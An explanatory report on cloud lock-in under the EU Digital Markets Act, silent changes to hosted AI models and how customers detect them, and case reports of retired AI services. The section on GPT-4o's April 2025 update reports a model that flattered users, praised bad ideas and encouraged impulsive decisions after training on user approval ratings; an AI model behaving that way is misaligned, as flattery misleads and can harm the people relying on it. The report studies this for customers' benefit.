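On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon and Microsoft "gatekeepers" for cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. No cloud service had previously fallen under these rules. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains that the law normally relies on size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mostly to businesses, so their individual users are hard to count, and neither Amazon Web Services nor Azure met the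 thresholds. The Commission therefore spent a year investigating whether to apply the label anyway.

The European Commission decided that the new EU rules should apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds because many businesses depend on them to reach their own customers, and because proprietary technical features make it hard to leave. The companies have held the leading position for nearly two decades, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). They now have six months to comply. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, and up to 20% for repeated breaches.

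*欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业* (张 and 张, 2026) reports that Amazon called the decision wrong on the facts and the law and said it would appeal. Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored the growing power of Google's cloud and AI products, and that this could distort competition instead of promoting it. Google is much closer to Microsoft in the world market, with 14% against 21%, than it is in Europe, so the objection has some force globally but less in the region the Commission regulates. It is stronger for AI, because the CMA also listed Google with Microsoft and Amazon as a strong supplier of AI services, with its own chips and models.

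It's hard to say how much the designation will change. Kirkwood expects two of the law's duties to apply fairly directly. Gatekeepers may not restrict users from switching between software services reached through the gatekeeper's platform, and they must let users move their data out continuously and in real time. But few of the other rules were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the current law can deal with unfair practices in the cloud.

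### From clouds to AI services

In July 2025 the CMA found that AI had "yet to materially alter" competition in cloud services. Few customers rented graphics processors, and most of those were AI developers. Graphics processors are no substitute for ordinary cloud computing, so new firms that rent them out do not take much business from Microsoft or Amazon. The large clouds earned more each year from selling access to models, but this was still a small part of their business and had led to little extra demand for their other services. Customers rarely chose a cloud because of its AI. The CMA expected all this to change over time.

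Less than a year later, the European Commission took a different view. In June 2026 it wrote in *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026) that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement," and that the two companies seemed to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems. This was a provisional view in a press release, and the evidence behind it is not public.

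The two authorities may not contradict each other. They asked different legal questions about different places, and the CMA collected much of its evidence in 2023 and 2024, before most companies ran agents. The simplest explanation for their different findings is that AI became more important. If so, many companies are now choosing a cloud for its AI, and that choice will be as hard to reverse as the ones the CMA studied.

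The CMA's findings should carry over best to the parts of an AI application that resemble ordinary cloud services, such as storage, access control, monitoring and the runtime. These account for most of the insurer's cost of leaving. An agent may make them harder to move, because each provider gives agents identities and records their actions in its own way. The Data Act will probably let the insurer export its claims, instructions and records. But it excludes material protected as the provider's trade secret or intellectual property, which would almost certainly include a closed model tuned on the insurer's examples.

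The findings apply least to the models themselves. Customers can buy several developers' models on one cloud, and in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, more than ten times the rate the CMA found for clouds. The comparison is rough, since a venture capital firm appears to have counted teams, while the CMA counted whole customers, many with older systems. AI buyers are also newer and still experimenting. But these differences would have to be very large to account for a tenfold gap, and the two figures are consistent with the technical evidence on what each kind of move involves.

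AI could also make clouds easier to leave. Microsoft and Amazon have adopted shared protocols that let agents connect to their services, and the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the work of switching "at least to a degree." However, the migration agent that Microsoft released in November 2025 mainly moves systems from a company's own machines to Azure. Providers have much less reason to build tools that help customers leave than tools that bring them in, so the more useful tools for leaving will probably come from rival clouds or independent firms.

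## Repeated tests: how hosted models change under a running application

A customer that stays with its provider can still end up with a different model. The insurer's claims sorter sends each claim to a model name, and any change the provider makes behind that name can affect how the sorter behaves. Since at least 2018, researchers have looked for such changes by sending the same inputs to the same services at intervals and comparing the answers.

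### How a change gets in

The simplest way for a hosted model to change under a running application is through a moving alias, a model name that the provider can point to a newer release. A fixed version is a name tied to one release. In October 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and it advised customers to use fixed versions in production. The two can be hard to tell apart by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias but "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to the same release, because the company changed its naming scheme with the 4.6 generation.

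Azure customers choose whether Microsoft moves a deployment to each new default version, moves it only when its current version retires, or leaves it alone, in which case it stops working when that version retires. Preview models are an exception, because Microsoft upgrades every deployment of them itself and advises against using them in production. Customers who never named a model can also get a new one when the default changes, as happened with Google's Memory Bank in June 2026.

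Besides the model itself, providers can change the filters that block some requests and answers, and any instructions of their own, known as a system prompt, that they place ahead of the customer's text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X, because of rogue employees or a bad update.

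The serving software and the chips can change too. To save money, a provider may quantise a model by storing its parameters in a shorter number format, such as 4 bits each instead of 16. This reduces memory use but slightly changes the model's calculations, which can change its answer when two answers were almost equally likely. Faults in the serving system can also affect responses. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

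### What a fixed version leaves open

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. It can still change the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which uses the model's probabilities to pick each word. Anthropic warns that these changes occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put the same questions about moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under the same model name. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of attempts in June and in none in August. Without reasoning, the effect of option order on the answers fell by about half. The model also began to refuse two questions about veterinary dilemmas.

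Another measure, how far answers shifted when a question asked about opposing an action instead of approving it, was the same in both months to three decimal places. A customer that tracked only this measure would have seen no change. Huang found no notice of the changes and could not tell which part of the serving system had caused them. The estimate for option order comes from only 11 groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave similar results. The change in reasoning is clearer. If the insurer had asked for a little reasoning on difficult claims, its sorter could have stopped reasoning between June and August without a new version or a code change.

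### Comparing answers

To test for a change, the insurer sends the model a set of questions with known answers, stores the replies, and later sends the same questions with the same settings. It then compares the replies one by one, because average scores can hide most of the changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer tests 1,000 questions in March and again in June, and accuracy falls from 92% to 90%.

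| | Right in June | Wrong in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 860 | 60 | 920 |
| Wrong in March | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The number of correct answers fell by only 20, but 100 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If each question is a type of claim, handlers who had learned which types to double-check would have to learn this again.

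McNemar's test checks whether such a fall could be due to chance. It ignores the 900 questions whose result stayed the same and compares the 60 that turned wrong (*b*) with the 40 that turned right (*c*):

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 40)² ÷ 100 = 4.0

If the model were equally likely to lose or gain a right answer, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the fall is just significant by the usual standard. With a common correction for small counts, the value is 3.61, just below that threshold, so the insurer should treat the result as a reason to investigate further. If the model had become two points less accurate and 100 answers flipped, the test would detect the fall only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,000 questions.

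McNemar's test measures only whether answers changed more often in one direction than the other. If 50 answers had turned wrong and 50 right, the test statistic would be zero, although 100 answers had changed. To find out whether 100 changes are unusual, the insurer has to know how many occur when the model stays the same. Models usually pick words partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, answers can vary because the provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the calculations.

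Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a "null test", which compares two samples from the same model. If two runs on the same afternoon in March differ on 30 questions, and the March and June runs differ on 100, the model's behaviour has probably changed. To find out how small a shift the method can detect, Kaplan also created changes of known size by training two small open-weight models on medical advice with a rising share of harmful answers. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so adding questions helped more than using a better judge.

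One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained on correct advice even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, so they are little evidence of how often providers' updates cause similar ones. But a test that covers only one reasoning setting can miss a change that appears under another, and Huang's results show that the amount of reasoning a model does can change while its name stays the same.

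A small change in the test can also look like a change in the model. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored the same items over 25 days before the US midterm elections. Every model's scores jumped from one day to the next, most likely because the order of the items had changed. For the presidential actions, scores 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart, except for Mistral, where the difference reached 1.0 after a change of system.

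### Image and speech services before ChatGPT

Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, tested the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. They sent the same photographs about every eight days and recorded the label each service was most confident in. One service, which the paper does not name, changed its top label for 16.19% of 1,650 personal photographs and for 5.85% of 5,000 images from a public collection. They describe the labels as generally stable, though not constant.

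Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels. People would hardly notice, but a program that looks for "dog" may ignore "Dog". Cummaudo and colleagues asked providers to let customers stay on the model version from a chosen date, which the main sellers of language models now offer in some form. All three services gave the same top label for fewer than 5% of images in each collection, so a developer unhappy with one service could not simply switch to another.

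Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) assembled a much larger record, *HAPI*, with 1,761,417 data points from 2020 to 2022. It covers six tasks, including recognising spoken commands, judging whether a review is positive and naming the objects in a picture. For each task, they tested three commercial services on three or four public datasets, giving 63 pairs of service and dataset. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the pairs.

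| Service and test | Accuracy | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, spoken digits, 2020 to 2021 | 74.7% to 78.0% | 20.6% |
| Amazon, film reviews, 2020 to 2022 | 79.1% to 78.1% | About 10% between test dates |
| Everypixel, objects in pictures, 2020 to 2022 | Down by more than 20% | More than 70% |
| Baidu, film reviews, 2020 to 2022 | 51.6% throughout | None |

IBM's service changed its answers on about 410 of 2,000 recordings, for a net gain of 66 correct answers. Chen and colleagues think many updates fix some errors and introduce others.

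Services also report their confidence in each answer, which can change independently of accuracy. Microsoft's average confidence on the spoken digits rose by 31.7 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, while its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.1%. If the insurer had people check every claim with a confidence below 80%, they would check fewer claims after a rise like that, even though the service was making slightly more mistakes.

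The 60% figure overstates how many separate updates the researchers found, because one update to a service can show up on every dataset used to test it. The tests were also six months to two years apart, so they don't show exactly when a service changed or how many times it changed between tests. *HAPI* remains useful because it compared individual answers, and researchers later used it to look for errors that several services share.

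### GPT-4 in 2023

Three members of the HAPI team, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, then studied language models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) they gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. In their first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

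Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the tests showed a change in behaviour but could not establish a loss of ability. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The June version's code often failed to run because the model put formatting marks around it, and the test did not check whether the code solved the problem.

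Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added as many composite numbers to the test as there were primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The researchers attributed part of GPT-4's fall to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on the new test, so the June result may still mostly reflect a default guess.

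The criticism was right about ability, but customers also have to deal with changes in behaviour. A program that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June because of the formatting around the code, even if the code itself was good. The distinction matters more when choosing a repair. New instructions or a few lines of code that strip the formatting may be enough if only the behaviour has changed, but customers have to find another model if the ability is lost.

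Kaplan reports that when the study repeated runs of the same version, the answers differed 2.8% of the time in one check and 7.0% in another. At those rates, 28 or 70 of the insurer's 1,000 answers would change without any update.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the March and June versions were openly different releases. The study comparing them therefore shows what a customer on a moving alias could expect from an update, not that OpenAI changed a fixed version.

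### Which model is answering

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run them independently and check whether a provider really serves that model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for four of Meta's Llama models at 31 endpoints, each an address where one provider serves one model. In one test, they asked each endpoint to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, collected about ten responses per passage, and compared them with responses from Meta's published weights.

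The comparison counts how often two responses to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. Let *A* be the average match between two responses from the reference model, *B* the average match between two from the endpoint, and *C* the average match between one response from each. The distance between the sources is *A* + *B* − 2*C*. If both run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is about zero. For example, invented averages of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.39 give a distance of 0.03. The researchers then estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

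Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's differed, as did several of Amazon Bedrock's, while Azure's and Together AI's passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the team did not share the results with any provider before publication. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The auditors accepted either of two common number formats as genuine, so a provider would not fail just for using the shorter one.

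A difference between endpoints does not always mean that one performs worse. On a coding test, endpoints that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the correlation was only moderate. In trials with models the team had deliberately altered, the method typically detected 77.4% of cases, so an endpoint that passes may still have changed.

A dishonest provider could try to recognise audits and answer them with the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this tactic and others, such as mixing a cheaper model's answers into the genuine ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to be harder to evade. The test takes one response from the endpoint per prompt and ranks it among many from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

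A provider can fail an audit even when it serves the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how providers choose settings for randomness and repetition, add default instructions and use different serving software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares an endpoint with only one reference setup may mistake these choices for a substituted model. Such audits also need the model's weights, which rules out GPT, Claude and Gemini. Outsiders can only compare those models' current answers with earlier ones.

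### Watching for changes over months

Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to detect changes in hosted models. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely alternatives along with each word. The team sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply, and compared the average probabilities from one day to the next. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a change after a single step of further training.

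Repeated tests of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025 found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the published weights never change. The tests found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, but those endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, which is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The method works only where the provider returns probabilities, and on OpenRouter only 23% of reachable endpoints did.

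The method in the follow-up by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of a model's replies. With randomness turned off, a model normally gives the same first word every time it receives the same input. The researchers searched for "border inputs", where two first words are almost tied and the model alternates between them. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model stops producing one of the words. They found border inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

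A separate test checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight changed. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. But the endpoints and the method were different, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more common. One of the eight changes appeared in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company began sending requests that named a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion.

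These studies mostly cover smaller hosts of open-weight models, and they count changes without measuring their size. Kaplan mentions a study closer to ordinary use, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can point to updated versions. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

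### Causes and harm

The monitoring methods raise the same alert whether the cause is new weights, a different graphics processor or a faulty router. Usually only the provider can explain the cause, and providers often don't. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

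Detecting a change is also weak evidence of harm. A method that can detect a single training step will pick up changes that don't affect how the insurer's claims are sorted. A change in capitalisation can stop a program from working even when the model is as good as before. Some harmful changes barely affect accuracy, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which had made the model excessively flattering.

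These studies are good evidence that hosted models change without customers being told. There is much less evidence that the changes regularly hurt those customers, because none of the studies followed a working application through an unannounced change and counted the wrong decisions, lost customers or hours of repair.

### What a customer can do, and what it costs

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compares hosted models with ordinary software libraries. A developer normally chooses which version of a library to use and tests a new release before adopting it. The paper recommends that customers manage language models the same way, although a provider may change a model without asking them.

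The main tool is a regression test, which reruns a fixed set of cases to check that what used to work still works. The insurer would choose a fixed version and run its labelled claims through the new version before the provider retires the old one. Someone then reads the claims whose result changed, because 60 new errors spread over many kinds of claim are less worrying than 60 injury claims sent to the motor team.

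Canary inputs are a smaller set, run much more often to give early warning. The insurer might use ten claims, including one in an awkward format and one with a graphic description of an injury that a stricter filter might block. Its program would check that each reply is a valid category, spelt and capitalised as expected, to catch the kinds of formatting problem that Cummaudo and colleagues and Chen, Zaharia and Zou found. A border input can also serve as a canary, though it detects changes that the insurer may not care about.

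The table compares the yearly cost of several checks on one model, at GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received. The first four figures come from the two studies by Chauvin and colleagues. The last is based on an assumed 1,000 claims of 1,500 tokens each, with 100-token replies.

| Check | How often | Cost a year | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | Hourly | $0.14 | Something changed, perhaps very slightly |
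| Border inputs | Hourly | $2.20 | Something changed, perhaps very slightly |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of whole responses | Hourly | $146 | The model writes differently |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Hourly | $332 | Accuracy in algebra changed |
| The insurer's own claims | Weekly | $296 | Claims sorting changed |

Labelling is again the larger cost. At three minutes a claim, 1,000 claims take 50 hours, and staff must replace old ones as policies and customers change. Investigating false alarms also takes time. A nightly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise about 18 a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold of 1% reduces that to about four but misses more real changes. A sensible compromise is to run the cheap checks hourly and the full set of claims weekly, as well as whenever a cheap check raises an alarm.

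To make it easier to work out what went wrong, the insurer should log the date of each request, the model name it asked for, the model name the provider reported, the settings and the exact instructions. Otherwise staff may blame the provider for a change that a colleague made to the instructions. Tests should also reach the model by the same route as the application. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line program, in its default configuration, added a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools to each request, so a developer who tested through it would be testing a different setup from the application's.

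After a bad update, the insurer can go back to the earlier fixed version if the provider still offers it. If not, it has to rewrite its instructions or try another model. A small firm with no labelled examples can still run a few canary inputs, but it will probably hear about most of the changes they miss from its customers.

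## Case reports: services withdrawn and updates that went wrong

A case report traces how a single withdrawal or bad update reached customers, which the repeated tests left out. It can show that a problem occurs and how, but not how often, because a customer who migrated in an afternoon has little reason to write about it. Providers' notices are reliable on dates but don't record how much work customers had to do. Forum posts give some idea of the work, but they come mostly from people who were having trouble.

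### IBM's Watson services

IBM began withdrawing Watson services early. In November 2015 it announced the end of its question-answering service, which disappeared around the end of that year. According to a reply on the programming forum Stack Overflow, IBM had split the service into its components because not every application needed all of them.

Later customers got about a year's notice. IBM bought AlchemyAPI, a text-analysis company, in 2015. *Retirement of AlchemyAPI service* (Devarajan, 2017) announced on 7 March 2017 that support would end exactly a year later and that IBM would then delete any copy still running. The table gives the dates for this and four later withdrawals, mostly from notices in IBM's programming documentation.

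| Service | Closed to new users | Ended | Where IBM sent customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlchemyAPI | 7 April 2017 | 7 March 2018 | Natural Language Understanding and Discovery |
| Personality Insights | 1 December 2020 | 1 December 2021 | Natural Language Understanding, as a partial substitute |
| Visual Recognition | 7 January 2021 | 1 December 2021 | No successor named |
| Natural Language Classifier | 9 September 2021 | 8 August 2022 | Natural Language Understanding |
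| Tone Analyzer | 24 February 2022 | 24 February 2023 | Natural Language Understanding |

IBM's Personality Insights estimated a writer's character traits from emails, tweets or other text. In an early version of *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*, a page for programmers, IBM recommended moving to Natural Language Understanding, which extracts things like keywords and sentiment. In a later version, IBM acknowledged that "no direct replacement exists". Customers could use the output of the suggested service, but had to build the step from sentiment to personality themselves. Hawkins (2024), in *Is it possible to map IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding to what*, was still asking how to do this in December 2024, three years after the shutdown.

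The year's notice also covered less than some customers thought. In *Use personality insights* (2020), a thread on IBM's forum, two customers reported in early December that they could no longer find the service, which they had expected to use for another year. They probably could not find it because IBM had closed it to new instances on 1 December and kept only existing ones running. A firm that needed a second instance, for a new client or a test system, had about a month to create it if it read the email IBM sent to paying users on 1 November.

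In *Watson PI Deprecated*, Jones (2020) asked how other companies with products built on the service planned to adjust. An IBM employee replied that IBM had frozen the service for several years and had therefore decided to end it. Another user, Martinez Vela, suggested a product from a different company.

IBM's withdrawal of Tone Analyzer also affected customers of BMC, which sells software for company help desks. BMC's virtual agent used the service to detect users' moods. BMC's *Deprecated and discontinued features* records that it stopped offering the function to new customers in April 2022 and that existing customers would lose it on 24 February 2023, the day IBM's service ended. IBM's decisions also forced BMC to move to a new version of Watson Discovery, IBM's document-search service. In September 2025, BMC itself chose to switch Watson off by default in favour of its own HelixGPT.

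Watson's best-known failure was in a different business, IBM's Watson Health division, which sold data analysis and treatment advice to hospitals. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project that missed its goals. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of the division to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for a reported $1 billion. The sale closed that June and the business became Merative. Four of the five developer services in the table had closed to new users before IBM announced the sale, so it is unlikely to be why they ended. Unlike MD Anderson, users of Personality Insights lost a service that worked. Hospitals that used the data products Merative took over mainly got a new supplier.

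IBM also withdrew services that had done well. In *Announcing Voice Agent with Watson Deprecation*, Mason (2021) told customers that IBM was removing this telephone service "not because it failed" but because Watson Assistant now included it, and promised that migration would take very little effort. That is the supplier's view, but it is plausible because most of the service's users already had Watson Assistant.

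### Microsoft: three years' notice, and a successor that is also ending

Microsoft usually gave longer notice for its older AI services. Its *Machine Learning Studio (classic) will retire on 31 August 2024* (2021) gave customers three years to leave a drag-and-drop tool for building models, though they could not start anything new in it after the first three months.

Customers leaving Studio (classic) had to upload their data again, use a table to find a replacement for each block and rebuild the experiment by hand, according to Microsoft's *Rebuild a Studio (classic) experiment in Azure Machine Learning*. Then they had to rebuild the web service that ran the model and reconnect their applications to it. In *Migrate models from Azure Machine Learning Studio (classic) v1*, Helena (2020) had asked for an easy way to migrate, and a Microsoft moderator answered that there would be no automatic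 tool because the two systems had completely different architectures.

Even a faithful rebuild could give different predictions, because the old tool used Microsoft's own code library and the new one uses open-source Python packages. A forced migration can therefore also be an unwanted update. If the insurer had built its claims sorter in the classic tool, it would have had to retest the sorter on labelled claims, even while staying with the same provider.

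The best-documented withdrawal of 2026 is Language Understanding (LUIS), a service that helped chatbots identify what a person wanted. *Retirement announcement* (YutongTie-MSFT, 2022) gave three years' notice that the service would end on 1 October 2025. A few months before that date, *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality* (PeytonFraser, 2025) moved the end to 31 March 2026 in response to customer feedback. So some customers still weren't ready after almost three years. Microsoft says all requests to LUIS have failed since the final date.

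Microsoft's recommended replacement was a newer service, conversational language understanding (CLU). Customers could export their LUIS application as a file, but they had to adapt it to the new format, import it, train a new model and test it. In a documentation change dated 30 March 2026, the day before LUIS stopped, Microsoft announced that CLU would itself retire on 31 March 2029. autotaker's *Diff Insight Report* (2026), a log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, records the change. A customer that finished moving to CLU on the last day had three years before it would have to move again. It may be able to retrain its model for only two of them, because Microsoft lists 31 March 2028 as the expiry date of the latest training configuration.

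Unclear notices caused trouble too. *Clarification needed* (Mohammad, 2026) describes a message seen on 13 February that Language Studio, the website for managing such projects, would retire three days later, while the documentation gave the date as 20 March 2027. Mohammad asked whether live chatbots would stop working. They would not, because only the website closes, and the projects and the addresses that applications call are unaffected (Microsoft, 2026).

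Some services ended with no successor. Microsoft's *Updates Archives* (2023) list retirement notices, dated 29 September 2023, for Personalizer, which chose what content to show a user, and for Anomaly Detector and Metrics Advisor, which looked for unusual values in data. All three were due to end on 1 October 2026, a date Microsoft kept in its 2026 list of retirements. Microsoft's *AI Services Anomaly Detector will be retired on 1 October 2026* (2023) gave instructions for filing a support request but named no replacement. Services still in preview got much less notice. Microsoft listed the retirement of its custom sentiment analysis in September 2024 and ended it on 10 January 2025.

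### Google: several moves in quick succession

Google Cloud's table of end dates for its AI services includes several that had themselves replaced earlier services. Suppose the insurer had trained its claims classifier in 2022 with AutoML Natural Language. Models there stopped working on 30 May 2024, so the insurer would have had to move to the Vertex AI equivalent, AutoML Text. On 15 September 2024 Google stopped letting customers train or update such classifiers in AutoML Text and directed them to Gemini. Existing models stopped working on 15 June 2025. If the insurer had then chosen Gemini 1.5 Flash, it would have had to move again in autumn 2025.

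The insurer moved three times in about 16 months, though it never chose to leave Google. It could have avoided at least one move by going straight to a newer Gemini model in 2024, but it would have had to guess that Google was about to retire AutoML Text.

A model's retirement could come as a surprise. 석봉_윤, in *Persistent 404 "Publisher Model not found" error for gemini-1.5-flash in Vertex AI*, describes calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash that kept failing although every setting looked right. The model had been retired, but the error message gave two possible causes, that the model did not exist or that the project lacked access, so the developer was checking permissions.

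Customers who had their own model file had an easier time. Google's *Cloud AI Platform Migration Guide*, written for users of its satellite-imagery service Earth Engine, describes uploading the model to Vertex AI and then changing the code that calls it. A console tool could do much of this work. Google deleted all models, metadata and deployments on the old AI Platform after the shutdown, so customers who had not migrated lost what they had there.

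When customers took no action, the outcome varied even between similar Google products. Google permanently deleted one kind of Vertex AI notebook (an online workspace for writing and running code) on 30 March 2026. It turned the other kind into an ordinary virtual machine, which customers were charged for until they removed it. An older Google Cloud notice listed 31 January 2025 as the end of AI Platform's prediction service, and the newer table lists 7 April. Google, like Microsoft, seems to have granted extra time near the end.

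### Retirement rules for language models

Language models have shorter lives than most of these services. The table compares the rules and practice of four providers as of late 2025.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | Automatic upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three months to a year in past cases | For aliases |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | For aliases |
| Google | End date published at release, usually a year or more ahead | For aliases |
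| Microsoft | At least 60 days, and normally at least a year on sale | Customer's choice, except for preview models |

OpenAI gave developers a year's notice before withdrawing the long-context version of GPT-4 but three months for GPT-4.5, which it had labelled a preview. Anthropic gave six months for Claude 3 Opus and less than three for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both longer than its minimum notice period. Neither company offered a standard way to pay for extra time on any of these models. Amazon introduced a standard extension on Bedrock for models with end dates after 1 February 2026, during which the model's maker could charge more.

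Sixty days is enough for the insurer if it has a labelled test set and somebody free to use it. It is tight for a hospital that must approve every change to its software, or a bank that releases new versions once a quarter. Developers may also have to change their code. In November 2026, Google Cloud said its new Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon models return an error if a request contains a setting that older Gemini models used to limit reasoning. In June 2026, Google also removed the older code module through which many developers called its models, a year after Google Cloud announced the removal, so some of them had to replace that too.

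Upgrading a hosted model within one provider costs the insurer 40,000, with 10,000 for code and 30,000 for rewriting and testing instructions. If a model lasts 12 months before the next forced move, upgrading adds about 3,300, or 17%, to a monthly model bill of 20,000. If it lasts 24 months, upgrading adds about 8%.

Retiring a model also loosens lock-in to its provider. Switching to another developer's model would normally cost the insurer 60,000, so the rival would have to be 25% cheaper for the insurer to recover that within 12 months. When its current model is retired, the insurer has to spend 40,000 whichever model it moves to. Choosing the rival adds only 20,000 for staff training and security reviews, so a discount of about 8% is enough. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to make moving to their own next model as easy as possible. Lock-in does not loosen in this way when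 a cloud provider retires one service among many, because the customer's data, access rules and other code stay where they are.

### GPT-4o's flattery and its removal

In the last week of April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

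During training, a reward signal scores a model's answers, and the model is adjusted to score higher. OpenAI had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It concluded that the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

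The trial failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and many people like being flattered, at least for a few days. A developer's regression test could also miss flattery if it checked only that answers were correct or that customers rated them highly. Developers who called a pinned version of GPT-4o through the API kept the old behaviour, so the update mainly harmed people using ChatGPT itself.

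Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Users complained, some because they had built their workflows around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth or had come to treat it as a companion. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was still hundreds of thousands of people.

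GPT-4o stayed available through the API throughout these events, so a developer with a few hundred users had more warning and more continuity than a paying ChatGPT subscriber. This is somewhat reassuring for firms that build their own applications, but firms whose staff simply use ChatGPT for work risk losing a model with little notice.

Other changes are smaller, and providers announce them. In February 2026 Microsoft broadened the detection of phone numbers in its tool for finding personal information. The change was made on Microsoft's servers and required no new code from customers. Broader detection may also flag more text that only resembles a phone number, so an insurer using the tool to black out personal details might find some policy numbers blacked out too. IBM's *QRadar Advisor with Watson* (2023) gave security teams a month's notice that a model would lose one of its data sources,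 and IBM expected no loss of quality. Neither notice gave customers an option to keep the old behaviour.

### Providers' reasons and customers' complaints

Cost is the most convincing reason for retiring a model. A provider has to keep a model loaded on expensive chips even when nobody is using it, and keep spare copies in case one fails. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

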